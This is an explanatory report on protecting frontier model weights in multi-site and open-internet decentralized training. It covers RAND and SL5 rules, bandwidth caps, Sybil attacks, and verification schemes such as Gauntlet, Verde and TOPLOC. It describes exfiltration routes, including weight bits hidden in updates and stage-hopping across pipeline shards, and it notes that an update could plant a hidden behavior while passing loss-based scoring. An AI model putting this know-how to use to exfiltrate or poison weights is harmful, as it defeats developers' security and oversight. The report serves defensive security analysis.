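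Pipeline parallelism offers more protection, because a site never needs the other site's layers. Suppose a model is split between two sites, each with a 2% chance of being compromised in a year. If the break-ins are independent, the chance that a thief gets both halves is 2% of 2%, or 0.04%. But an intruder at one site may be able to reach the other through their trusted connection. If the chance of that is 50%, the probability of losing both halves rises to 2%, the same as for a single site with the whole model. If the chance is 10%, the probability is about 0.4%. Splitting the model is therefore only worthwhile if the developer also restricts movement between the sites.

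Part of a model may be valuable too. RAND warns that a quarter of the weights might be enough for dangerous capabilities in a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of many subnetworks. The developer also still has to assemble the full model somewhere to test and release it, so that site holds all the weights, wherever the training took place.

### The chance that at least one site falls

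When every site has a full copy, the chance of theft grows with each one. If each of *n* sites has the same yearly chance *p* of a compromise that exposes the weights, and the sites are independent,

chance that at least one falls = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If each of five sites has an independent 2% chance of having the weights stolen, the chance of a theft from at least one is 1 − 0.98⁵ = 9.6%, nearly five times the risk of one site. With ten sites it is 18%. Nobody has good data on the real risk per site, so the formula is more useful for comparing arrangements than for predicting thefts.

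The result also changes a lot with the assumptions. Each row below describes five sites with full copies.

| Assumption | Yearly chance of theft |
|---|---|
| Independent sites, 2% each | 9.6% |
| Same, but half of each site's risk comes from a flaw they all share | 5.9% |
| Smaller sites, 1.2% each | 5.9% |
| Four sites at 1% and one at 10% | 13.5% |
| Equal sites at 2%, but the attacker can try only one | 2% |

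Breaches at real sites are not independent, because one flaw in shared software or hardware can let an attacker into all of them. This makes the total risk of theft lower than the formula suggests, because a thief gains little from a second copy of the weights. That is not a reason to make all sites alike, since a shared flaw would also let a saboteur stop the whole run at once.

If each site holds a full copy of the weights, the trusted path between sites doesn't change the risk to the weights, because a thief has the model after the first break-in. The path does matter if one site also holds something the others lack, such as training data or research code.

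Smaller sites may be safer individually because they need fewer people. Suppose half of a large site's 2% risk depends on its size, and the other half comes from things that every site has, such as an entrance, a network connection and a management system. If the site is split into five, each small site has a 1.2% risk: the fixed 1% plus a fifth of the size-dependent 1%. Their combined risk is still almost three times that of the single large site.

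The worst case in the table has one weak site and four strong ones. Improving the weak site from 10% to 1% would lower the total risk from 13.5% to 4.9%, while halving the risk at all four strong sites would only lower it to 11.8%. An attacker with time to study the sites will find the weak one, so a developer should spend any additional security money there first.

As the last row shows, the 9.6% figure assumes that an attacker tries every site. A small criminal group might be able to try only one. The SL5 draft addresses operations comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with up to a billion dollars, and such an attacker could try them all.

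### Fewer copies and fewer people

RAND's main advice is to keep all copies of the weights on a few controlled, monitored systems. At Security Level 3 (SL3), which should stop criminal syndicates and insiders, a developer may keep separate copies for training, research and customers, but employees can't make more. Several people, including a senior executive, must approve each copy of the full weights that goes to a new data center, and the developer must record it.

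SL3 also limits how many people may have each type of access. Up to 100 people may run their own code on the weights through an interface that restricts the output. Up to 50 may work with the weights directly on an isolated network, and only 20 may make copies.

These numbers apply to the whole organization, so they become harder to meet with each added site. The 45 people needed to staff five SL5 sites would nearly fill the 50 places for direct access, although permission to guard the machines is separate from permission to read the weights. RAND's experts disagreed strongly about how many people should have access. Some said the weights can't be secure unless the number falls to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or impractical.

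Training sites are also only some of the sites that hold the weights. A developer that already serves a model to customers from 20 sites, each with a 2% yearly risk of theft, has a 33% yearly chance of theft under the simple formula. Four more training sites raise it to 38%. They would raise it by a much larger proportion before release, or for a model that the developer only uses internally.

### Limits on outgoing data

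Model weights are much larger than most of the data people need from a model. A developer can therefore cap how much data leaves the machines that hold the weights, so that even a successful intruder would need years to get a copy out. RAND suggests a cap of less than 1% of the model's size per year for researchers who run their own code. At SL4 and above, hardware has to enforce the cap.

This works for answering customers' questions. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (Sarbakysh and Moskvin, 2026) estimates that a group of machines serving a model with 671 billion weights must exchange about a megabyte per second with the outside. Training the same model takes about 100,000 times as much.

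Synchronization breaks the cap completely. A model with ten trillion weights at two bytes each takes up 20 terabytes, or 160 terabits:

160 terabits ÷ 100 Tbps = 1.6 seconds

A link of that size can transmit the whole model in less time than most training steps take. A yearly cap of 1% of the model's size would let the developer send 200 gigabytes a year, so a single 20-terabyte update would use up 100 years' allowance. RAND also advises assuming that the useful part of a model is at most a tenth of its size in memory, because a thief could store each weight in 4 bits and might not need every weight. That assumption lowers the cap to 20 gigabytes a year, so one update would use up 1,000 years' allowance.

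Low-communication training needs a much smaller link, but it doesn't solve the problem. The simulation in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* gives 2.2 Gbps for a model of 5 billion weights, two data centers and one-second steps. The model takes up 10 gigabytes, so

80 gigabits ÷ 2.2 Gbps ≈ 36 seconds

That is one and a half rounds of 24 steps. A link that has to deliver all the fragments within 24 seconds needs 3.3 Gbps, which is enough to carry the model in exactly one round. If the sites compress their changes to 4 bits per number, the simulated rate falls to 0.53 Gbps, but a thief who compresses the weights the same way needs 38 seconds to copy them. Google trained a 12-billion-weight model across four regions at 2 to 5 Gbps, and copying its uncompressed weights at those rates would take 38 to 96 seconds.

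If an update has one number for every weight, any link that can carry the update in one round can also carry the whole model in one round at the same precision. Letting each site train on its own for longer between exchanges makes the rounds less frequent, but each round still moves as much data as a copy of the model.

Sarbakysh and Moskvin trained a model with 8 billion weights on two machines, using DiLoCo to exchange updates only every 500 steps. Traffic between the machines fell from over 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes, which is still six times the size of the model.

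In one study, a bandwidth cap of 1 megabyte per second made training runs impractical. The cap was meant to let an outside inspector confirm that nobody is training, and it is far too loose to prevent theft. A 4-bit copy of the 671-billion-weight model could leave in under four days. At RAND's example cap of 400 kilobytes per hour, the same copy would take about 96 years.

A filter at the site's boundary can't reliably let updates through while blocking weights, because both are long lists of numbers and an intruder can disguise weights as updates. The intruder could hide one bit of each weight in the last digit of each number in an update. This would barely affect training, and after four rounds a 4-bit copy of the model would have left the site.

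The developer could exempt the inter-site link from the cap and limit every other exit. This has some merit because weights that an intruder sends over the link only reach a site that already has them. To steal them, the intruder also needs the link's keys, a compromised encryptor or another way out at the far end. But Thiergart and colleagues value the cap because it works even when every other defense has failed. With the exemption, the cap no longer protects the weights if the link's encryption fails.

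### Weight enclaves in a single building

The SL5 draft of March 2026 avoids the exemption by keeping the weights in one place. It describes two nested networks. The larger has no connection to the outside world but can span several data centers and offices joined by encrypted links. Inside it are *weight enclaves*, which contain the machines that work directly with the weights, including those for training. Each enclave must be in a single physical facility, and hardware caps its outgoing traffic.

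A developer may have enclaves at several facilities but cannot connect them directly by network. Any data above the cap has to travel on encrypted physical media, such as a case of drives. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that this may make training across distant sites infeasible. They have not yet set a value for the cap, but it would have to be far below what synchronization needs.

A second rule requires all enclave traffic that leaves the hardened area to run through a *protected distribution system* (armored conduit with alarms), even if the traffic is encrypted. A company can build this between neighboring buildings, but it is hard to imagine one doing so along 2,000 km of roadside trench.

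The single-facility rule could still change, because the paper leaves open whether encryptors can protect a long link against the most capable states and invites evidence on this. If nobody can secure such a link, the rule on physical media stays and severely restricts multi-site training or rules it out.

An attacker has years to tamper with the few devices on a long link, which sit at known places, and success gives access to everything that crosses it. But a pair of encryptors is small and simple compared with the thousands of machines behind it, so engineers can examine it much more thoroughly. This probably makes long links safe enough against criminals and most states, but nobody outside the intelligence agencies has the evidence to decide whether they are safe enough for SL5.

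Physical drives can also spread malware because they connect to machines at both ends, and isolated networks have been infected this way before. RAND cites the 2008 infection of US military networks, which began with a USB drive that someone picked up in a parking lot, and the Stuxnet attack on Iran's nuclear program, in which a mechanic reportedly plugged in a USB device. A receiving site would have to check every drive as if an attacker had supplied it.

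### Daily exchange by courier

The draft gives only one example of training under this rule, and calls the example speculative. It is reinforcement learning with a daily exchange of gradients on physical media. The following estimate assumes 20 terabytes on ten fast drives, two sites 1,000 km apart, and couriers who leave both sites at the same time.

| Stage | By plane | By road |
|---|---|---|
| Write and check the drives | 1 hour | 1 hour |
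| Reach the airport | 1 hour | – |
| Main journey | 2 hours | 12.5 hours |
| Reach the other site | 1 hour | – |
| Inspect and read the drives | 1.5 hours | 1.5 hours |
| Total | 6.5 hours | 15 hours |

A case of drives can carry enough data. Twenty terabytes a day averages 1.9 Gbps, about the speed of the slower connections in Google's run across four regions, and more drives would fit in the same case.

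The delay is much harder to accept. If both sites stop while the drives travel by plane, they train for 17.5 hours a day and together do the work of about one and a half sites. If the drives go by truck, the sites train for nine hours a day and together do less than one site could do alone. Two sites that stop for the exchange get more done than one site training alone only if the exchange takes less than half the day.

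The sites could keep training in the meantime and apply each other's changes late. With five-second steps, the changes would be about 4,700 steps old on arrival, and the sites would take 17,280 steps between exchanges. Google's experiments delayed changes by only two steps, and the DiLoCo run over three supercomputers already lost quality with 1,000 steps between exchanges. No published result suggests that pre-training would work well with one exchange a day.

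Reinforcement learning looks more promising because its steps are much longer. At ten minutes per step, a day has 144 steps, which is within the range researchers have tried for pre-training. Experiments would need to test whether the same interval suits reinforcement learning.

### Why developers still want several sites

Electricity is the strongest reason to split training across sites. If one location can't power the largest runs, a developer that follows the single-facility rule has to train more slowly or use less computing power, while a rival that ignores the rule doesn't. Security costs add to the difficulty. Nevo argues in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that no existing facility can both make full use of frontier AI and defend it against the most capable states, and expects full-scale secure facilities to cost tens of billions of dollars. Building several would multiply much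 of that cost.

Resilience is a limited reason to add a second site, because a developer can get most of it on one campus. In Google's simulated chip failures, the gains came from dividing a run into several learners, which don't need to be at different sites.

Only a distant second site protects against a regional blackout, a flood or an attack on the building. Thiergart worries about sabotage once AI systems do most AI research, because a developer that loses weeks then might never catch up. RAND notes that soldiers entered data centers across Myanmar during the 2021 coup. A single site with the only copy of a model would be an obvious target. But the second site doesn't have to train the model to provide this protection. It can store encrypted checkpoints with the keys elsewhere, so a thief there would get only ciphertext.

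The draft's strictest rules cover only models above a capability threshold that each organization sets. Developers could also combine the two approaches by pre-training a model across several sites, then moving it into one enclave before it crosses that threshold. This would be difficult to time, because a developer may not realize how capable the model has become.

Even with a single data center, some of the work would happen elsewhere. Thiergart thinks it would be extremely hard to persuade leading engineers to move to a remote site, so the draft allows offices in cities such as San Francisco to join the larger network.

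### What developers disclose about their sites

Published security plans describe whole companies rather than individual sites. In May 2025, Thiergart estimated that most leading developers were just completing SL2, which should stop skilled but opportunistic attackers, and were moving toward SL3. A few had perhaps started on parts of SL4, and some were well behind the rest. The estimate was an informal judgment based on contact with the companies, and it is now a year and a half old.

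Nevo criticized Google DeepMind's public plan to apply only SL2 to models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties, and criticized OpenAI for not publicly committing to any concrete security measures for comparable models. Both companies may have changed their plans since.

Anthropic's stricter set of safeguards, ASL-3, includes limits on outgoing bandwidth, according to Sarbakysh and Moskvin. They don't say whether the limits cover traffic between data centers, for which a multi-site run would need an exception.

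Using several cloud providers makes it harder to protect every site equally. Each provider has its own staff, buildings and management systems, and Thiergart and colleagues point out that commercial accelerators differ in how well they can hide data from their host computers. The same written policy can therefore protect two sites differently. RAND would require any supplier that could reach the weights to be as secure as the developer, but no leading developer appears to have published a site-by-site comparison that would let outsiders check this. The most informative figure would be the security level of the weakest site that holds a complete copy of the weights.

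## Training over the open internet with unknown participants

Some projects train models over the ordinary internet, on computers owned by volunteers or paid strangers. Encrypting the connections still keeps outsiders from reading or altering the traffic, but it doesn't protect against the participants themselves, who have the keys and can send whatever they like.

Most of these projects also have less to keep secret, because they publish the weights. Covenant AI, for example, released its largest model under an open license. The main problem for these projects is false work, which a participant may submit to damage the model or to collect a reward for computation it never did. Pluralis Research is an exception because it needs to keep its weights secret. It wants contributors to share the income from selling access to a model, and few people would pay for access if a contributor could copy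 the weights.

### The main runs

Kryś and colleagues call training *decentralized* when a community supplies the computers and no central body coordinates them. In 2025 they knew of no project that fully met this description. The runs in the table don't fully meet it either, because each relied on a company to approve participants, score their work or combine their results.

| Run | Weights | Participants | Result |
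|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (Prime Intellect, 2024) | 10 billion | up to 14 approved nodes | MMLU 32.7 |
| Consilience (Nous Research, 2025) | 40 billion | approved nodes | MMLU 24.2 |
| INTELLECT-2 (Prime Intellect, 2025) | 32 billion | over 800 nodes, open | perhaps weaker than its starting model |
| Covenant-72B (Covenant AI, 2026) | 72 billion | at least 70 identities, open | MMLU 67.1 |
| Pluralis-8B (Pluralis, 2026) | 8.6 billion | 330 nodes, open after screening | slightly behind a run in one cluster |

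The MMLU scores come from a comparison in *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026). Consilience is a model from Psyche, Nous Research's network for training over the internet. Guessing on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, scores about 25, so the tested Consilience checkpoint did no better than chance. In an announcement quoted in *INTELLECT-1 Release*, Prime Intellect described INTELLECT-1 as ten times larger than the company's earlier work.

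Covenant-72B did much better. It slightly beat Meta's Llama 2 70B on MMLU (67.1 against 65.6), although Llama 2 had trained on nearly twice as much text. It scored lower on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning (80.6 against 84.3). Strangers on the internet had roughly matched a good open model from 2023, three years after its release. Participation was open only in a limited sense, because Covenant AI expected each participant to have at least eight of NVIDIA's B200 data center GPUs.

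INTELLECT-2 was a reinforcement learning run that started from an existing model, QwQ-32B. Kryś and colleagues cite tests in which the resulting model seemed to do worse than QwQ-32B, but they can't tell whether the decentralized training caused this. Prime Intellect trained its successor, INTELLECT-3, in a centralized setting.

Pluralis-8B, the newest of these runs, took place in May and June 2026 and used mostly consumer GPUs. It divided the model into seven pipeline stages, and each contributor held only one. According to *Agora*, it processed 63% as much text per unit of computing power as a conventional cluster would.

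All of this is tiny by frontier standards. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimates that the largest such runs used about a thousandth of the computation of leading models. By the usual rule of six operations per weight and token, Covenant-72B took

6 × 72 billion × 1.1 trillion ≈ 4.8 × 10²³ operations

Epoch AI puts the training speed of Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta at about 3 × 10²⁰ operations per second. At that speed, training Covenant-72B would take about 26 minutes, and training Pluralis-8B would take less than two minutes.

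Decentralized training runs have grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with five-fold for frontier runs. Epoch AI calculates that decentralized runs would catch up in about five and a half years if both trends held, but it doubts that volunteers can gather enough computers to sustain that growth. It thinks trust problems are solvable, but *Democratizing LLM Training with the Edge* lists them as open.

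### False identities

In a *Sybil attack*, one person poses as many participants. This undermines every rule that relies on an honest majority, including the median and Krum. Covenant-72B combined at most 20 updates per round, so someone who supplied 11 of them would have a majority.

A project can make it harder for one participant to hold many identities by requiring real work from each one. The hardware requirement for Covenant-72B does this, but only if the project can tell real work from copied work. Otherwise, one server could supply updates under ten names. Lidin and colleagues counted at least 70 identities and call this a lower bound on the number of participants, because identities can change hands. But one person could hold several identities, so the number of people might be smaller than 70.

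Pluralis screened contributors through a central service that checked each machine's memory, connection and software, then signed a short-lived credential that other machines could verify. Pluralis could expel a participant simply by refusing to renew the credential. The credential proves that Pluralis admitted a machine, but not that its owner is honest or has only one machine. The software check is also weak on its own, because a computer's owner can often make an altered program look like the approved one unless protected hardware signs the report of what is running.

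Pluralis therefore kept the most sensitive jobs for itself. It ran the first and last stages, four machines in each of the stages in between, and all the machines that averaged weights. Contributors could still influence those averages. Workers that had processed more text had more effect on the average, and each worker counted how much it had processed, so a dishonest contributor could exaggerate the amount unless Pluralis checked it against other records.

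### Scoring updates by their effect

Covenant-72B used a scoring system called Gauntlet to catch copied, skipped and harmful work. A program called the *validator* applies one participant's update to the model and measures the prediction error on a small batch of text before and after:

score = loss before − loss after

The validator does this on text that it assigned to the participant and on other text. An honest update normally lowers the loss more on the assigned text, for example by 0.012 compared with 0.009 on the rest, because a model improves most on what it has just trained on. If someone submits a copy of this update under another name, it lowers the loss by about 0.009 on both, because it wasn't trained on the copier's assigned text. Which reduction is larger is then random, and the copier gets a negative score whenever the loss falls more on the other text.

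One bad score could be bad luck, so the validator keeps a ranking over many rounds. If a copier has an even chance of a negative score on each check, its chance of getting through ten checks without a negative score is 0.1%. A copier whose assigned text overlaps with the victim's would be harder to catch.

To save computation, the validator scores only some participants in each round, but it runs quicker checks on everyone, such as whether their copy of the model is up to date. It also scales each update relative to the median size, so a participant can't dominate the average by sending very large numbers. Anyone who skips the work and sends random numbers should score near zero or below.

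*Covenant-72B* doesn't report how often cheating went undetected or how often honest participants were wrongly flagged. On average, 24.4 participants submitted updates in a round and 16.9 had theirs accepted. The rejected updates include faulty ones and good ones left out because at most 20 could be accepted in a round, so the difference doesn't measure cheating.

This method assumes that the validator is honest and that participants can't predict which text it will use. It also assumes that harm shows up in the loss, so an update that improves ordinary predictions while planting a hidden behavior could earn a good score.

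### Repeating the work

Repeating the calculation is a more direct check, but duplicating every worker takes up half the machines. Dolatabadi and colleagues avoid this in SENTINEL by using trusted checking machines. A checker replaces any signal it flags with the running average, and false alarms had no visible effect on the training curves.

*Secure Distributed Training at Scale*, a 2021 paper by Gorbunov, Borzunov and colleagues, uses random audits instead. A public random number determines which examples each participant trains on, so anyone with the weights can repeat the calculation. Participants publish a hash of their gradient before the exchange, which prevents them from changing it later. After each step, a joint random draw picks some participants to check others. The checkers recompute the gradients of the participants they are checking instead of producing new ones. If a checker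 reports a mismatch, the rest of the group repeats the calculation and expels whichever of the two lied.

With 16 participants and one check per step, checking takes about 6% of the computing power. A participant who cheats at every step has a 4% chance of going 50 steps without being caught. Cheaters who work together have better odds, because a dishonest checker can cover for a partner. If seven of the 16 collude, as in some of the paper's experiments, each has about a 15% chance of going 50 steps without being caught.

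The audits assume that most participants are honest, that the training data is public, and that each participant can hold the whole model. They also require that no single participant can control the random draw. An expelled cheater could return under a new name, so the paper proposes that newcomers do honest work for a while before their gradients count.

Verde, a procedure from the company Gensyn, needs only one honest participant. The customer gives the same job to two or more participants, who publish hashes of their results. If the hashes match, the customer accepts the result. If they differ, a referee finds the first disagreement in three stages:

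1. The referee compares hashes of saved checkpoints, starting in the middle of the run, and halves the range each time. For 1,000 steps, this takes about ten comparisons.
2. It compares the operations within the first disputed step. For 10,000 operations, this takes about 14 more comparisons if it can halve the range in the same way.
3. It repeats the one operation where the inputs agree but the outputs don't, and rejects the participant whose output is wrong.

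The referee does almost no computation, but the customer pays for the whole job at least twice. Verde also needs results that match to the last bit, so that an honest participant can't lose a dispute through rounding. Gensyn built a library, RepOps, that produces identical results by fixing the order of additions on all supported hardware. But if all the participants collude, their hashes match and the referee never gets involved. The procedure suits a self-contained job such as fine-tuning better than a shared run, where others may build on a false update before anyone settles the dispute.

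### False answers in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a project can have unknown participants generate answers, which are slow to produce but quick to check. In INTELLECT-2, the machines that generated answers used four times as much computation as those that trained the model, according to Epoch AI. A dishonest participant could save money by using a smaller model or lower precision. The project can regrade an answer to a math problem, but a correct answer doesn't show which model wrote it.

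Prime Intellect's TOPLOC makes a fingerprint of the model's intermediate results. For every 32 tokens, the participant takes the 128 largest values from the model's last layer, with their positions, and packs them into 258 bytes. Storing all the values for those tokens would take about 262 kilobytes for a model with 8 billion weights. The checker runs the finished text through the correct model and compares its own largest values with the fingerprint, allowing for small rounding differences. This is much faster than generating the text, because the checker can process all the tokens at once instead of one after another.

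In the published tests, TOPLOC caught every change of model, prompt or precision and raised no false alarms, but this doesn't guarantee the same results in other cases. The method relies on the checker having the same version of the weights, and on the largest values staying nearly the same on different GPUs.

A participant can still cheat by writing an answer with a model that needs less compute, then running the correct model over it once to make a valid fingerprint. INTELLECT-2 therefore also checked whether the correct model would plausibly have chosen those tokens. A fixed formula selected each participant's problems, so participants couldn't pick only easy ones. An attacker who runs the correct model can still discard answers until one suits them, and the fingerprint doesn't show the discarded attempts.

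### Flooding a run or walking out

Participants can also disrupt a run by overloading it, stalling during an exchange or leaving together. Pluralis received over 3.3 million requests to join from 612 network addresses and refused 99.98% of them, mostly because the run was full. Many of the requests probably came from volunteers' software that kept retrying, but they show how much traffic a few hundred computers can cause. Pluralis used a queue to admit newcomers gradually, because each arrival makes the machines reorganize the shared directory they use to find each other.

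Because the run allows only 60 contributors at a time, someone with many identities could take most of the places, do little work and keep honest volunteers out. Pluralis has its own machines in every stage, so the run would continue, but more slowly.

In tests, Pluralis disconnected up to five simulated contributors during an exchange of weights, and more than 90% of the data still got through. During the real run, many contributors left at once around step 40,000. The training loss recovered within a few thousand steps, about two days at the run's average pace. Workers that failed two of three exchanges shut themselves down. A hostile worker could disable that rule, but the averaging machines also dropped any sender that took too long.

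Participants in the Covenant-72B training run uploaded their updates to cloud storage instead of connecting directly to each other, and spare participants could replace any who left. This design makes individual participants harder to attack but leaves the run dependent on the storage provider and the validator.

### Shards that stop fitting together

Pipeline parallelism keeps each participant from seeing the whole model at once, but an attacker can leave, rejoin under another name and collect a different stage of the model each time. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (Long, Koneputugodage and colleagues, 2025) proposes a defense from Pluralis that makes stages copied at different times incompatible.

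Suppose the first stage multiplies its input by 3 and the second multiplies the result by 4. Every so often, the first stage picks a random factor, multiplies its own weight by it and tells the second stage to divide by it:

| Change | First stage | Second stage | Whole model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3 | 4 | 12 |
| Factor 2 | 6 | 2 | 12 |
| Factor 5 | 30 | 0.4 | 12 |
| Factor 0.5 | 15 | 0.8 | 12 |

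The whole model always multiplies by 12. A thief who copies the first stage after the first change and the second stage after the third gets a model that multiplies by 6 × 0.8 = 4.8. To repair it, the thief needs the product of the two later factors, 5 × 0.5 = 2.5. The thief was present for the last change, so they know the 0.5 but not the 5.

A real stage has matrices instead of single numbers, so the factor is a random matrix *T*:

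new output weights = old output weights × *T*

new input weights of the next stage = *T*⁻¹ × old input weights

For a model with a hidden dimension of 2,048, *T* has about 4.2 million entries. Long and colleagues use *orthogonal* matrices, which rotate or reflect vectors without changing their length, so rounding errors build up slowly. Anyone who takes part in one change can convert weights between that round and the one before, so newcomers must wait two rounds to get a stage.

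#### Cost and compatibility

Changing the matrices every 100 training steps added 1.6% to training time and less than 1% to memory use. The tests used three sizes of GPT-2, and the final loss hardly changed. The smallest model's loss was 3.27 with the changes and 3.28 without them, and the largest model's was 3.17 with them and 3.16 without. Matrices that also stretched the vectors did much worse at stronger settings, raising the largest model's loss to as much as 5.13.

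When a finished model answers users, a change every 30 seconds adds about 3% to response time, 0.1% to network traffic and 10% to GPU memory. After 10,000 changes at 32-bit precision, the perplexity of two small language models had shifted by less than 0.01. At 16 bits, the models needed a high-precision copy on disk to avoid serious errors.

The method doesn't work with every optimizer. AdamW, which was used to train Pluralis-8B, stores averages of squared gradients. Squaring removes the plus and minus signs needed to convert these averages, so the experiments used an optimizer called Muon instead. Pluralis also kept the first and last stages of Pluralis-8B, so contributors couldn't collect the whole model. But 20 of its 32 layers were in stages open to contributors, and a thief who collected those could try to train replacements for the rest.

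#### Attacks on the method

One attack is to join stages of the model from different points in training and fine-tune the result. Long and colleagues tried this on a Llama model with 1 billion weights. The joined model was at first no better than a random one, with a perplexity above 60,000. Reducing the perplexity to 20 took at least 60% of the computation needed to train a new model to that level, and reducing it to 17 took roughly 80%.

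These figures probably overstate how well the defense works, because the test treated every layer as a separate stage. Pluralis-8B has only six boundaries between its seven stages, so a thief would have fewer mismatches to repair. Even at 60% of the cost of the full training run, repairing a stolen model would save money for an attacker who could afford that run.

In a second attack, the attacker calculates the missing matrix. An attacker who sees the intermediate results that the same text produces at a boundary at two different times can use them to work out how the matrices changed in between. Long and colleagues argue that the same training text is very unlikely to pass through an attacker's machines twice, and that comparisons with other copies of a stage would expose anyone who injects false data to force a match. Their argument is weaker once the model serves the public, because a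 customer who also runs some of the machines could submit the same long text many times and wait for it to reach those machines.

#### What colluding participants can achieve

For a transformer, an attacker who hops between stages needs to capture all of them within three consecutive rounds. Suppose the attacker controls a share *p* of all machines, each stage has *R* copies, and the system assigns machines at random in each round. The chance of seeing a given stage within three rounds is

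*q* = 1 − (1 − *p*)³ᴿ

and with *S* stages, the chance of success over *T* rounds is about

1 − (1 − *q*ˢ)ᵀ

The table applies this to a large pool of machines that runs 20 stages, with ten copies of each, for 100,000 rounds.

| Attacker's share of machines | Chance of getting the model |
|---|---|
| 1% | 1 in 5 million |
| 2% | 1.4% |
| 3% | 97% |
| 5% | nearly 100% |

Without the changing matrices, an attacker with 1% of the machines would have a 99% chance of collecting every stage within 76 rounds. The method therefore protects much better against a small attacker, but it can fail long before attackers are a majority. Adding copies of each stage also helps the attacker, since a 1% share with 20 copies is about as dangerous as a 2% share with ten.

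Long and colleagues would let machines keep their stage instead of reassigning them every round. This makes hopping between stages much harder, but it could help attackers who stay in one. A participant that stays can record every matrix used at both of its stage's boundaries, although the rules say to discard them. A group with a machine in every second stage would learn the changes at all the boundaries, so it could visit the other stages at different times and convert their weights to match. In a 20-stage model, the group would need long-term places in ten stages, which it could gain one at a time. The published odds don't cover this case.

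Long and colleagues ran all their experiments on single machines, so nobody has shown how the method performs with real delays, failures and hostile participants. They also warn that if nobody can assemble the weights, nobody can inspect them for dangerous behavior, and that a group hosting a harmful model this way would be hard to shut down.
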